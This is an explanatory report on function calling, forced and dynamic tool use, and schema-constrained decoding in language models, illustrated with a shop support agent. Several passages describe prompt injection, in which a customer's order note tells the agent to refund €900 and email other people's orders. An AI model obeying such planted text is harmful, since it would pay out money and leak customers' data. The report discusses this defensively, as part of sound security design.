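# Function calling, specified tool use and dynamic tool use in language models

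## What a tool call is and three ways of offering tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. To make it useful for more than conversation, developers use tools to connect it to databases, payment systems, mail servers and other software. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database lookup, that the model can request. Customer-service agents and coding assistants work this way. Names for the technique include function calling, tool calling and tool use.

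Developers can offer tools in three ways. They can give the model a fixed list and let it choose freely, require or limit the call, or let the list change while the model works. The choice affects how much the developer controls, how predictable the system is, and how much damage a bad call can do.

### Why a model cannot act by itself

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_T$ after an input $x$ is therefore a product of small steps:

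$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Apart from what a model learned in training, all the information it uses must fit in its context window. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the answer in progress. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to a "working memory". The newest Claude models can hold a million tokens in the window, though Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills.

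This process has no effect on the outside world, so a model can write "I have refunded your order" without any money moving. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* likewise makes the developer responsible for running the function. The application is the program that sends requests to the model, runs the tools and returns their results.

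*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models learn the behaviour of tools by using them, defines a tool as $t=\{n,d,p,e\}$, where $n$ is the name, $d$ the description, $p$ the parameter specification and $e$ the executable function. The model sees only the first three, which make up the tool definition. The function $e$ stays in the application.

Take an online shop that uses a model to answer customers' messages. The shop gives this support agent three tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the items, the price, the delivery status and any note the customer left. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and sends the money back. `send_email` takes an address and a text. The definition of the second might look like this:

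```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds all or part of an order to the original payment method. Look up the order first. Cannot be undone.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The `parameters` field holds the argument schema, written in a common notation for describing the structure of data. The description affects how well a model uses the tool, even though it looks like a comment for human readers. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor.

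The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between perception tools, which fetch information, action tools, which change something, and computation tools. `get_order` is a perception tool. The other two tools in the example are action tools, and mistakes with them are harder to undo.

### The five steps of a tool call

A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. OpenAI describes tool calling as a five-step exchange. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

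1. The application sends the model the customer's message together with the three tool definitions. OpenAI's servers insert the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the head of the prompt, so they take up room in the context window and the shop pays for them as input.
2. The model returns a tool call. It contains the name `get_order`, the argument `order_id` with the value 4417, and an identifier for this particular call.
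3. The application reads the call and runs its own `get_order` code against the shop's database.
4. The application sends a second request. This one repeats the definitions and the conversation, and adds the call and its result under the same identifier.
5. The model answers the customer or makes another call. Here it now has the price, €39, so a call to `issue_refund` is the likely next output, and the application goes back to the third step.

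Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling* implements the whole loop in nine lines of code. While the model's response contains tool calls, the program runs them, appends the results and queries the model again. When a response contains none, the program returns the text. One response may contain several calls, such as two order lookups, so the model needs the identifiers to match each result to its call.

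The vendor sometimes takes over the third step. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches on its own servers, and a single request can then cover several rounds of searching before the developer receives a response. The shop still runs its own tools, so when the model requests a refund, ordinary code can reject any amount above €100 or hold it until an employee approves. This check works the same however the shop offers its tools.

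Each round of the tool-call loop sends the earlier material again, which adds to the cost. A prompt cache makes later requests cheaper and faster by storing the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. On Claude Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost $0.20 from the cache and $4 without it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, tool definitions come first in the prompt, so editing one normally invalidates the entire cache.

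The second notion is prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. It is a security concern here because tool results enter the same context window as the shop's instructions. For example, a customer could write in the note on order 4417 that the agent must refund €900 and email other people's orders to a certain address, and `get_order` would put that note in the context window.

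### Tool use before the structured call

Before commercial APIs offered a format for tool calls, researchers read the calls out of the model's plain text. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed a model, without any further training, a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions such as `search[entity]`. When the model wrote an action, a program looked the term up in Wikipedia and added the result to the text. On Fever, a fact-checking test, this reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, it scored slightly lower than reasoning without tools, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. The method depended heavily on its examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that even swapping in synonyms could affect performance.

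In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call tools, so that the skill was stored in its weights. They had a model of 6.7 billion parameters insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results improved the model's prediction of the following words by a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. During use, the software stopped the model whenever it wrote the marker that precedes a result, ran the call, inserted the result and let the model continue. Later work built on this. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from prompting to training on examples and then to reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward.

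### Four decisions

Schick and colleagues trained their model to settle when to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. They had already settled something else themselves, namely that there would be five tools, among them a calculator and a calendar. Every system of this kind involves the same four decisions:

- which tools exist for the model;
- whether the model makes a call at this point;
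- which tool it calls;
- with what arguments.

The first concerns what goes into the prompt. The other three are settled by the tokens the model writes: it either opens a call or continues with prose, and if it opens a call, it writes a tool name and then the arguments. Taking any of these three choices away from the model requires intervening in how it generates tokens. Schick and colleagues used a crude way of doing this in their comparison runs, setting the probability of the marker that opens a call to zero so that the model could not call any tool.

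A call can use the right tool and still have the wrong arguments. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a model asked "What's the weather?" with no place name may ask for one, but it may also fill in New York. In the shop, a guessed order number could produce a refund on somebody else's order. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the shop's code can supply the order number, so the refund function doesn't need an `order_id` field that the model could fill in wrongly.

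### Three modes

From here on, this report uses "function calling" in a narrow sense, where the developer chooses the tools before the conversation starts and the model makes the remaining decisions, including whether to call a tool and which one. The support agent has the same three tools throughout the conversation. On each turn it may look up the order, issue the refund, or apologise without calling a tool.

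Specified tool use keeps the list but lets the developer constrain the second and third decisions for each request, before the model writes anything. The developer can forbid calls, limit the choice to a subset of tools, or require a call. The last option, called forced tool choice, is the strongest, and the developer can either name the tool or let the model pick one. The shop could force `get_order` on a customer's first message, so that no reply goes out before a lookup. The model would still supply the arguments, and if the customer forgot to mention an order number, it would have to put something in the field. Strict mode, which guarantees that arguments match the schema, does not prevent this, because an invented order number has the correct form.

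In dynamic tool use, the list of available tools can change during the conversation, and the developer doesn't always decide alone what is on it. The application may add `issue_refund` once the customer has logged in. The model may use a tool search to find and load a deferred tool, whose full definition stays out of the context window until the model needs it. An outside party may also change the list, as can happen with servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting such servers to AI applications.

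| Mode | Which tools exist | Whether to call | Which tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Developer, in advance | Model, each turn | Model, each turn | Model |
| Specified tool use | Developer, in advance | Developer, if the request demands or forbids a call; otherwise model | Developer, wholly or in part; otherwise model | Model |
| Dynamic tool use | Application, model or outside server, during the work | Usually model | Usually model | Model |

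Wang and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, but based it on the number of tools. A single designated tool required no selection. Five or ten could go into the prompt for the model to choose from, while hundreds would not fit, so a separate retrieval program had to shortlist them first. Having many tools is still a reason to load them late, but if we sort by who decides, a list of three tools can be as dynamic as a list of three thousand.

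The vendors do not divide the field this way. In OpenAI's and Google's documentation, "function calling" covers the entire mechanism, including forced calls, and Anthropic treats it as a synonym for "tool use". In all three APIs, one setting in the request separates function calling from specified tool use. OpenAI and Anthropic call this setting `tool_choice`, while Google refers to function calling modes.

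| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses freely | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| Model must call some tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Model must call one named tool | the function's name | `tool` plus the name | `ANY` with one allowed name |
| Only a subset is open to the model | `allowed_tools` | no such value | a list of allowed names |
| No calls | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

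The table omits some differences. Google also has a `VALIDATED` mode, in which the model can answer in prose but any call it makes must follow the schema. Anthropic no longer accepts `any` or `tool` on most of its newest models.

Real systems mix the modes. In OpenAI's API, `tool_choice` still applies to tools loaded by a search, so a developer can let the model find its tools and then require it to use one. The shop might force `get_order` on the first message, let the agent choose freely after that, and add `issue_refund` only after a login. One conversation would then use all three modes, so it is better to classify each request by mode than the whole product.

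### Control, predictability and safety

Control here means what the developer can rule out. A shop can rule out refunds by the agent if it never offers `issue_refund` and its code rejects calls to tools it hasn't offered. Asking the agent in the prompt to be careful with refunds may be useful, but it makes some outputs less likely without ruling any out.

Predictability is how consistently the same input produces the same behaviour. Some variation is normal, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a small difference early in an output can affect whether the model calls a tool. A developer can remove this uncertainty by forcing a particular tool, but the arguments can still vary.

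Safety concerns the harm that a wrong or manipulated call can do. An agent can be tightly controlled and predictable but still unsafe. For example, one that had to call `issue_refund` on every message would soon use up the shop's money. Safety also depends on the combination of tools. An agent with only `get_order` can read a malicious note but has no tool for acting on it. If it also has `send_email`, the same note can cause it to send a customer's data to a stranger.

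## OpenAI's function calling, where the model decides when to call

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI released two models, `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, that could answer a request with a structured call to a function. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company fine-tuned them to detect from the user's input when to call a function, and to respond in JSON, a text format for structured data, with arguments that fit the function's definition.

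ReAct had already used worked examples in the prompt to get a model to write its actions as plain text. In *OpenAI*, a weblog entry from the same day, Willison (2023) called the release "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". The model no longer needed worked examples, so a developer only had to describe the functions.

OpenAI suggested several uses. A chatbot could answer questions by calling outside tools, and a program could turn "How many orders did Acme, Inc. place last month?" into a database query. A developer could also extract data from text without a working function, by describing a made-up `extract_people_data` function, sending the model a Wikipedia article, and reading people's names and birthdays from the arguments the model returns.

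The release added two fields to a request. `functions` held the function definitions, and `function_call` let the developer ask for one function by name, so specified tool use has been available since function calling was released. By default, the model decided when to call a function, and it still does. When `tool_choice` is `auto`, the model can make zero, one or several calls in a response, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*.

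### The interface in the GPT-6 models

The two fields are now `tools` and `tool_choice`. The models have changed more than the fields, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

In 2023 developers sent their functions through Chat Completions, an interface in which the application keeps track of the conversation. In the newer Responses API, the application can instead pass the identifier of the previous response and let OpenAI supply the history, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra accept tools only through the Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept them through Chat Completions, but only when reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers) is switched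 off.

With reasoning models, an application that returns a tool result must now also return the model's reasoning from before the call. From GPT-6.2 on, the API drops that reasoning if the application has edited an earlier part of the conversation, such as an old tool call. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that answers can then get worse and that the model may use tokens repeating earlier work.

For the online shop, a full definition of `get_order` in the Responses format could look like this:

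```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Returns the items, price in euros, delivery status and customer note for one order. Use it before answering any question about an order. If the customer has not given an order number, ask for it.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Four-digit number from the confirmation email, e.g. 4417"
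      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The line `additionalProperties` bars any field that the schema doesn't list, and `strict` turns on the guarantee that the arguments match the schema.

For the broken kettle in order 4417, and leaving out the reasoning, this is what the model and the application exchange before the final reply:

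```json
[
  {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_a1",
   "name": "get_order",
   "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"4417\"}"},

  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_a1",
   "output": "{\"items\":[\"kettle\"],\"price\":39,\"status\":\"delivered\",\"note\":\"\"}"},

  {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_b2",
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"4417\",\"amount\":39}"},

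  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_b2",
   "output": "{\"status\":\"refunded\"}"}
]
```

The model produces the `function_call` items, and the shop's code answers each one with a `function_call_output` item that has the same `call_id`. The arguments arrive as a string, which the code must decode to get the order number. After the model receives the last result, it tells the customer that a €39 refund is on its way.

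The interface did not require the model to look up the order first. The model could have called `issue_refund` right away, but it would have had to guess the amount.

### From definition to prompt, and from tokens to call

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, so the JSON definitions must be converted to text and the model's text converted back to JSON. OpenAI inserts the definitions in a syntax the model was trained on. OpenAI (2025) published the entire format for gpt-oss, its family of open models, under the name harmony.

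Harmony rewrites each definition as a type declaration in the style of TypeScript, a programming language. `get_order` becomes roughly this:

```typescript
namespace functions {

// Returns the items, price in euros, delivery status and customer
// note for one order. Use it before answering any question about
// an order. If the customer has not given an order number, ask for it.
type get_order = (_: {
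// Four-digit number from the confirmation email, e.g. 4417
order_id: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

The description has become a code comment. Every function has the return type `any`, so the declaration doesn't specify what the function returns. The description has to include the fact that `get_order` returns a price if the model is to have that information before the call.

To call the function, the model writes a message with a header and a body. The header names a channel: `analysis` for reasoning, `commentary` for function calls, or `final` for text meant for the user. For a call, the header also names a recipient, here `to=functions.get_order`. The body is `{"order_id":"4417"}`. The model then writes a special token reserved for the end of a call, and the software stops generating. A finished answer ends with a different token.

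All of this is ordinary next-token prediction. The decision to call a function consists only of these token choices, so any change in the context window can affect it, including a reworded function description or a longer conversation.

A parser then turns the tokens into the structured object that the developer receives. Harmony's parser can work token by token, tracking the channel, recipient and content. Other model families use different syntaxes for their calls. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes how Dynamo, a system for running models on servers, extracts these calls from raw output and returns them in OpenAI's format. Dynamo has its own parsers for many models and can fall back on those of the underlying engine. A parser error can therefore garble a call, and NVIDIA asks developers who report a garbled call to capture the raw output with token probabilities so that engineers can locate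 the error.

The result of the call goes back into the prompt as a message whose role is the function's name. OpenAI ranks conflicting instructions by role, with system highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. A customer's note that demands a €900 refund arrives in a tool message, so the shop's own instructions should take precedence over it. But the model itself applies this ranking as it processes the prompt, and no separate program enforces it.

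Anthropic documents the system prompt that its API builds for the same purpose. The prompt starts with "In this environment you have access to a set of tools", followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions (still in JSON Schema), the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration. Harmony instead puts the developer's instructions above the tools. Claude's calls also have a different format, with strings written as they are and lists and objects written in JSON. The output resembles XML, a tag-based format, but need not be valid XML because Anthropic parses it with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Developers see little of this, since both APIs accept a JSON schema and return a structured call.

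### How a model learns to call

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss does not work correctly without the harmony format, because the models were trained to converse and call functions in that format. Lambert describes how such training generally works.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example conversations. Each example starts with a list of tools and includes the correct calls. In one of Lambert's records, the tool finds video game giveaways by type, and a user asks for giveaways "for beta access and games". The target output is two calls, one with the type `beta` and one with `game`. Human-written examples are expensive, so developers generate most of this data with models or have a model label its own text, as Schick and colleagues did for Toolformer. One such dataset, ToolBench, covers more than 16,000 real-world APIs.

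The examples also contain tool results, which the model should read but has no reason to learn to write. Developers therefore usually mask them. In a standard form, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens that follow it, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should produce and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. Without the mask, training would reward the model for predicting the price of order 4417, which it can only know by looking it up.

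Supervised examples teach the format and the basic choice of tool. Lambert notes that a further round of training on preferences, where the model learns from comparisons of better and worse trajectories, can improve the decision whether to call a tool or answer directly. For tasks with many steps, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The model works through a whole task with real or simulated tools and receives one reward at the end, for instance for completing it. Training then maximises the expected reward

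$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_T(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the full sequence of calls and results, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's behaviour, and $r_T$ is the reward after the last step. No one labels the individual calls as right or wrong. An unnecessary lookup in a successful task earns as much as no lookup, unless the designers subtract something for it.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with two common tools, a browser and a Python interpreter. The browser has functions to search, open a page and find text in it. If developers offer these tools, OpenAI advises them to reproduce the original definitions, because the model is more reliable with those. Developers' own functions go into a separate group so that their names don't collide with those of the functions used in training.

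No model was trained on the shop's `get_order`, so the model has to apply a general skill to a definition it reads for the first time. OpenAI suggests further fine-tuning for difficult tasks or large numbers of functions, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model. A shop that uses it has to improve function calling by changing the prompt and the function definitions instead.

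### Several calls in one response

Lambert's giveaway example has two calls in one answer. Parallel calls like these save time when the lookups are independent. If a customer asks about orders 4417 and 4452, the model can request both lookups at once, and the application can run them at the same time. OpenAI recommends that developers write code that can handle several calls, even when they expect only one.

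The model writes all the calls in a batch before it receives any of the results. This is harmless for two lookups, but if it requests `get_order` and `issue_refund` together, it sets the refund amount before it has the price.

A developer can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits each response to zero or one call. OpenAI recommends this for a 2025 version of GPT-4.1 nano because it sometimes called the same tool several times in one response. The setting is also useful for fine-tuned models, because OpenAI disables strict mode for their calls when they make several at once.

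The switch does not limit the number of calls in a conversation. After one refund, the model can issue another in its next response, so a shop that wants to prevent this needs code that rejects a second refund on the same order.

GPT-6 Astra added asynchronous function calls. Normally the model's turn pauses until the result of a call arrives. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains that a developer can mark a function with `async: true` to let the model continue while the application runs it. The support agent could ask the courier to trace a parcel, then explain the returns policy while it waits for the result.

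The model also has to decide when to wait. Developers can define a waiting function that the model calls when it can't go on without a result. In its sample code, OpenAI also instructs the model to use the actual result when it arrives and "never invent it", because a model that keeps writing in the meantime could make up a plausible answer.

### The description as the developer's main lever

In function calling, the model chooses when to call a tool and which one to call. The developer can influence these choices only indirectly, through the text the model reads first. According to a comment in OpenAI's programming library, the model uses a function's description "to choose when and how to call the function".

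If the shop had described `get_order` only as "Gets an order," the name and schema would still show that it takes an order number. But the model would have to guess whether the result includes the price, whether to check the order before every answer, and what to do if the customer gives no number. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" to find such gaps, which is to consider whether a new employee could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If the employee would have to ask questions, OpenAI recommends adding the answers to the prompt.

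Anthropic provides an optional field for sample inputs and recommends it for tools with nested or format-sensitive arguments. OpenAI suggests adding examples to address recurring failures but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse, so developers have to test whether examples help the model they are using.

Longer descriptions cost money. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Rojas, so twenty definitions of 200 tokens each would add about three cents to every request that can't use the prompt cache. That is a small expense when handling a refund, but a large one for a service with millions of short conversations.

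Even a good description only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, as do the customer's message and everything else in the context window. In a related case, OpenAI says explicitly that writing a required output format into the prompt of gpt-oss influences the model but doesn't guarantee the format, so a developer who needs a guarantee must enforce it during generation. Similarly, writing "Look up the order first" in the description of `issue_refund` makes an early refund call less likely, but the API will still return that call if the model writes it.

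OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than its predecessors, but is also more sensitive to instructions in files it reads while working. Unclear or conflicting guidance in such a file can make it stop early, so a shop that moves to this model should check its old help texts and policy documents as well as its tool definitions.

### Design advice that leaves the model less to decide

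Some of the official advice works differently. It changes the functions themselves, so that fewer decisions depend on the model's reading of a description.

For example, OpenAI's guide advises developers to leave out arguments that the code already has, so its refund function, `submit_refund()`, takes none. The model can't make a mistake in an argument it doesn't write, and a malicious note can't change that argument. The shop could handle identity the same way. If a customer has logged in, the code behind `get_order` has their identity and can block access to anyone else's orders, whatever order number the model supplies.

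Functions that always run one after the other should be combined into one. OpenAI's example is an application that always calls `mark_location()` after `query_location()`, where the marking logic can move into the query function. Similarly, if the shop confirms every refund by email, `issue_refund` can send the confirmation itself. This saves a round trip to the model and prevents the model from skipping the email. If the model called a separate email function after only 98 of every 100 refunds, one customer in fifty would get no confirmation.

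Anthropic recommends a broader kind of merging, in which related operations such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change become one tool with an `action` argument. Having fewer tools makes the choice between them less ambiguous, but the model must then choose the operation in the arguments. This would suit the shop poorly. If `get_order` and `issue_refund` became one `manage_order` tool, the shop could no longer permit lookups and block refunds by tool name, and its code would have to inspect the arguments of every call.

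An earlier version of OpenAI's guide also advised developers to design schemas that "make invalid states unrepresentable", a maxim from programming. Its example is `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows `on` and `off` to be both true or both false. A single field with the permitted values `on` and `off` prevents this. The shop would have the same problem if `issue_refund` had a yes-or-no field for a full refund next to the amount, since the model could then mark a €5 refund as full when the customer had paid more.

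A schema can require the amount to be a number, but it can't limit the amount to the price of this particular order, because the price is in the database. The code behind the function should make that check.

OpenAI also recommends starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions, as a soft guideline, and loading rarely used ones later.

### What a fixed list settles

Before the first customer writes, the shop can work out the worst that each of its three tools could do. `get_order` could expose any order that its code allows it to return. `issue_refund` could pay out up to whatever limit its code sets. `send_email` could send any text to any address. No tools will be added during the conversation, so the review stays valid until a developer changes a tool's definition or code.

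The review can't establish how often the agent will issue a refund, in what order it will use its tools, or what arguments it will give them. These depend on the model and can change when the model does. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions. With the same three definitions, a customer who forgets the order number would more often be asked for it. The shop probably wants this, but nobody there made the change. OpenAI also supplies a prompt that pushes the model back towards acting without asking. In 2023, OpenAI conceded that a new version could do worse on some tasks, and it let developers stay on a fixed version for that reason.

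The 2023 announcement also cited a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output led a model to perform unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The shop can't follow the first recommendation because its order records contain notes that customers wrote, but it can hold each refund until the customer or an employee confirms it.

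According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 developers using its hosted agent service have been able to let a model approve or deny tool requests instead of a person. The reviewing model considers the intent of the conversation and the risk. This is faster than asking an employee, but approval depends on another model's judgement, whereas a €100 limit in the shop's code applies regardless of what either model writes.

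## Strict mode, which enforces the schema while the model writes

A good function description makes a well-formed call likely, but the model can still send a price as text, leave out a required field or add one that isn't in the schema. In late 2023 OpenAI added JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but didn't tie it to a particular schema. Strict mode followed in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that `gpt-4-0613`, one of the first two models with function calling, scored below 40% on the company's own test of following complex schemas. Training alone brought the newer `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to 93%, and strict mode brought it to 100%.

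The last seven points came from constrained decoding, which means blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar.

### How the mask works

1. Before the model writes anything, the engine (the software that enforces the schema) turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed.
2. Before each token, a parser takes the text so far and works out which tokens could come next.
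3. The engine masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and the software draws a token from them as usual.

If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for others, the new probability is

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,m(u)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

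OpenAI's sample weather function has a `units` field that allows only `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in kelvin, and the model gives `kelvin` a probability of 0.5, `celsius` 0.3 and `fahrenheit` 0.2, with each word treated as one token. The mask removes `kelvin`, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.5 raises `celsius` to 0.6 and `fahrenheit` to 0.4. The call is certain to be valid, but it can't specify kelvin. The model can still convert the result afterwards, but if it reports a Celsius reading as kelvin, the answer is off by about 273 degrees.

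The second step is the hard one to do quickly, because tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. A single token may contain both an opening brace and a quotation mark. The set of allowed tokens also keeps changing. In OpenAI's example, an output can start with a brace, but another brace after `{"val` would break the schema. Engines therefore do much of the work in advance. The method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses the model's vocabulary together with the grammar's basic symbols, so the decoder doesn't have to check combinations that can't occur. OpenAI also processes each new schema once and stores the result. In 2024 the processing delayed the first request by up to 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one.

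OpenAI chose context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves and so can describe objects nested to any depth. Some other engines use finite-state machines, which can't do this in general and may fail to match brackets in deeply nested JSON.

Developers can't add a mask from outside unless they have access to the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out services such as OpenAI's for this reason. Without that access, developers are left with rejection sampling, in which the application generates complete outputs, discards the invalid ones, and still pays for them.

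### What strict mode asks of a schema

OpenAI recommends always turning strict mode on. It has three requirements:

- every object in the schema must set `additionalProperties` to false;
- every field must appear in the `required` list;
- the schema may use only the features of JSON Schema that OpenAI supports.

Under the second rule, a developer can still make a field optional in effect by allowing `null` as a value. If `order_id` in the support agent's `get_order` accepts a string or `null`, a model with no order number can pass `null`, and the shop's code can reply that the model should ask the customer. The model can still invent a number, but the schema no longer requires it to supply a string. For fields with a fixed list of values, OpenAI's sample adds `null` to the type but not to the list. Standard JSON Schema would still reject `null` there, so developers should test such fields.

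If a developer sets `strict` to true and the schema breaks a strict-mode rule, the API rejects the request. If the developer omits `strict`, the Responses API tries to rewrite the schema to follow the rules. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort calling, and the only notice is `strict: false` in the returned tool. Chat Completions defaults to non-strict mode. Developers who need a guarantee that calls match the schema should therefore set `strict` to true.

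Even in strict mode, the output doesn't always match the schema. The model may refuse an unsafe request, in which case the API returns a refusal instead. Generation may also hit the token limit before the arguments are complete. In 2024 strict mode didn't work with parallel calls, but OpenAI's current guide lists that restriction only for fine-tuned models.

Anthropic offers the same setting, `strict: true` on a tool definition. On models that still accept a forced call, developers can combine it with `tool_choice: any` to guarantee both a call and arguments that match the schema.

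### Engines and the schemas they can handle

JSON Schema has many features, and engines support different subsets of them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six systems on them: the open engines Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the grammar module of llama.cpp, plus the services of OpenAI and Google. It reports how many schemas each system accepted and how many of those the system then produced valid output for.

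| System | Function-call schemas: accepted | Function-call schemas: valid output | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
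| Google | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The open engines all ran the same Llama model with one billion parameters, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The figures are also from January 2025. OpenAI and Google rejected most of the hard schemas, and OpenAI's outputs were valid for every hard schema it accepted. XGrammar accepted more hard schemas than any other engine but produced valid output for fewer than half of those it accepted.

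Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar accepted invalid data in 38 of them and Guidance in one. Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories and XGrammar in three. Developers see a compile error before launch, but they get no warning when an engine is too permissive. A shop that runs an open model on its own servers should therefore check the arguments again after generation.

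For ordinary function schemas the gain was small, since even this tiny model got 90% right without a mask. On those schemas, generation was faster with Guidance than without a mask, at 6.4 milliseconds per token compared with 15.4, because Guidance fills in text without running the model wherever the grammar leaves only one option, such as a field name. Outlines was slower, at 30.3 milliseconds per token, and first took 3.5 seconds to compile the schema.

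OpenAI now uses LLGuidance, from the Guidance project, for custom tools, which take free text instead of JSON arguments. A developer can supply a grammar for that text, for example to enforce a date format.

### How masking can distort the choice

In the weather example the mask had to act only once. When a word takes several tokens, step-by-step masking can favour the wrong one.

Suppose the shop adds a `reason` field to `issue_refund`, with `broken` and `delayed` as the allowed values. For the kettle, the unmasked model would write `defective` with probability 0.60, `broken` with 0.35 and `delayed` with 0.05. Assume that `broken` is one token and that the other two words start with the token `de`, which therefore has a probability of 0.65. The mask allows `de` because `delayed` starts with it. If the software draws `de`, the grammar rules out `defective`, so the model has to finish the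 word as `delayed`. As a result, 65% of the calls give `delayed`, which is the wrong reason for the refund.

Removing `defective` from the list of whole words and rescaling would give a much better result: `broken` would get 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, and `delayed` 12.5%. To sample from that distribution, the decoder would have to weight each token by its prospects:

$$p^*(t\mid s)\;\propto\;p(t\mid s)\,c(s,t)$$

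Here $s$ is the text so far and $c(s,t)$ is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if left unmasked after writing $t$. This is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, for `de` and 1 for `broken`. The ordinary mask treats both tokens the same.

In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar accepts five-digit binary strings, but a string that starts with 0 may continue only with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings. If the model considers all strings equally likely, 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. With masking it has a probability of 1/2, because half of all outputs start with 0 and every one of those must become 00000. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves more generally that a common class of fast decoders samples from the product of the masked probabilities at each step, which isn't the model's own distribution restricted to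 valid outputs.

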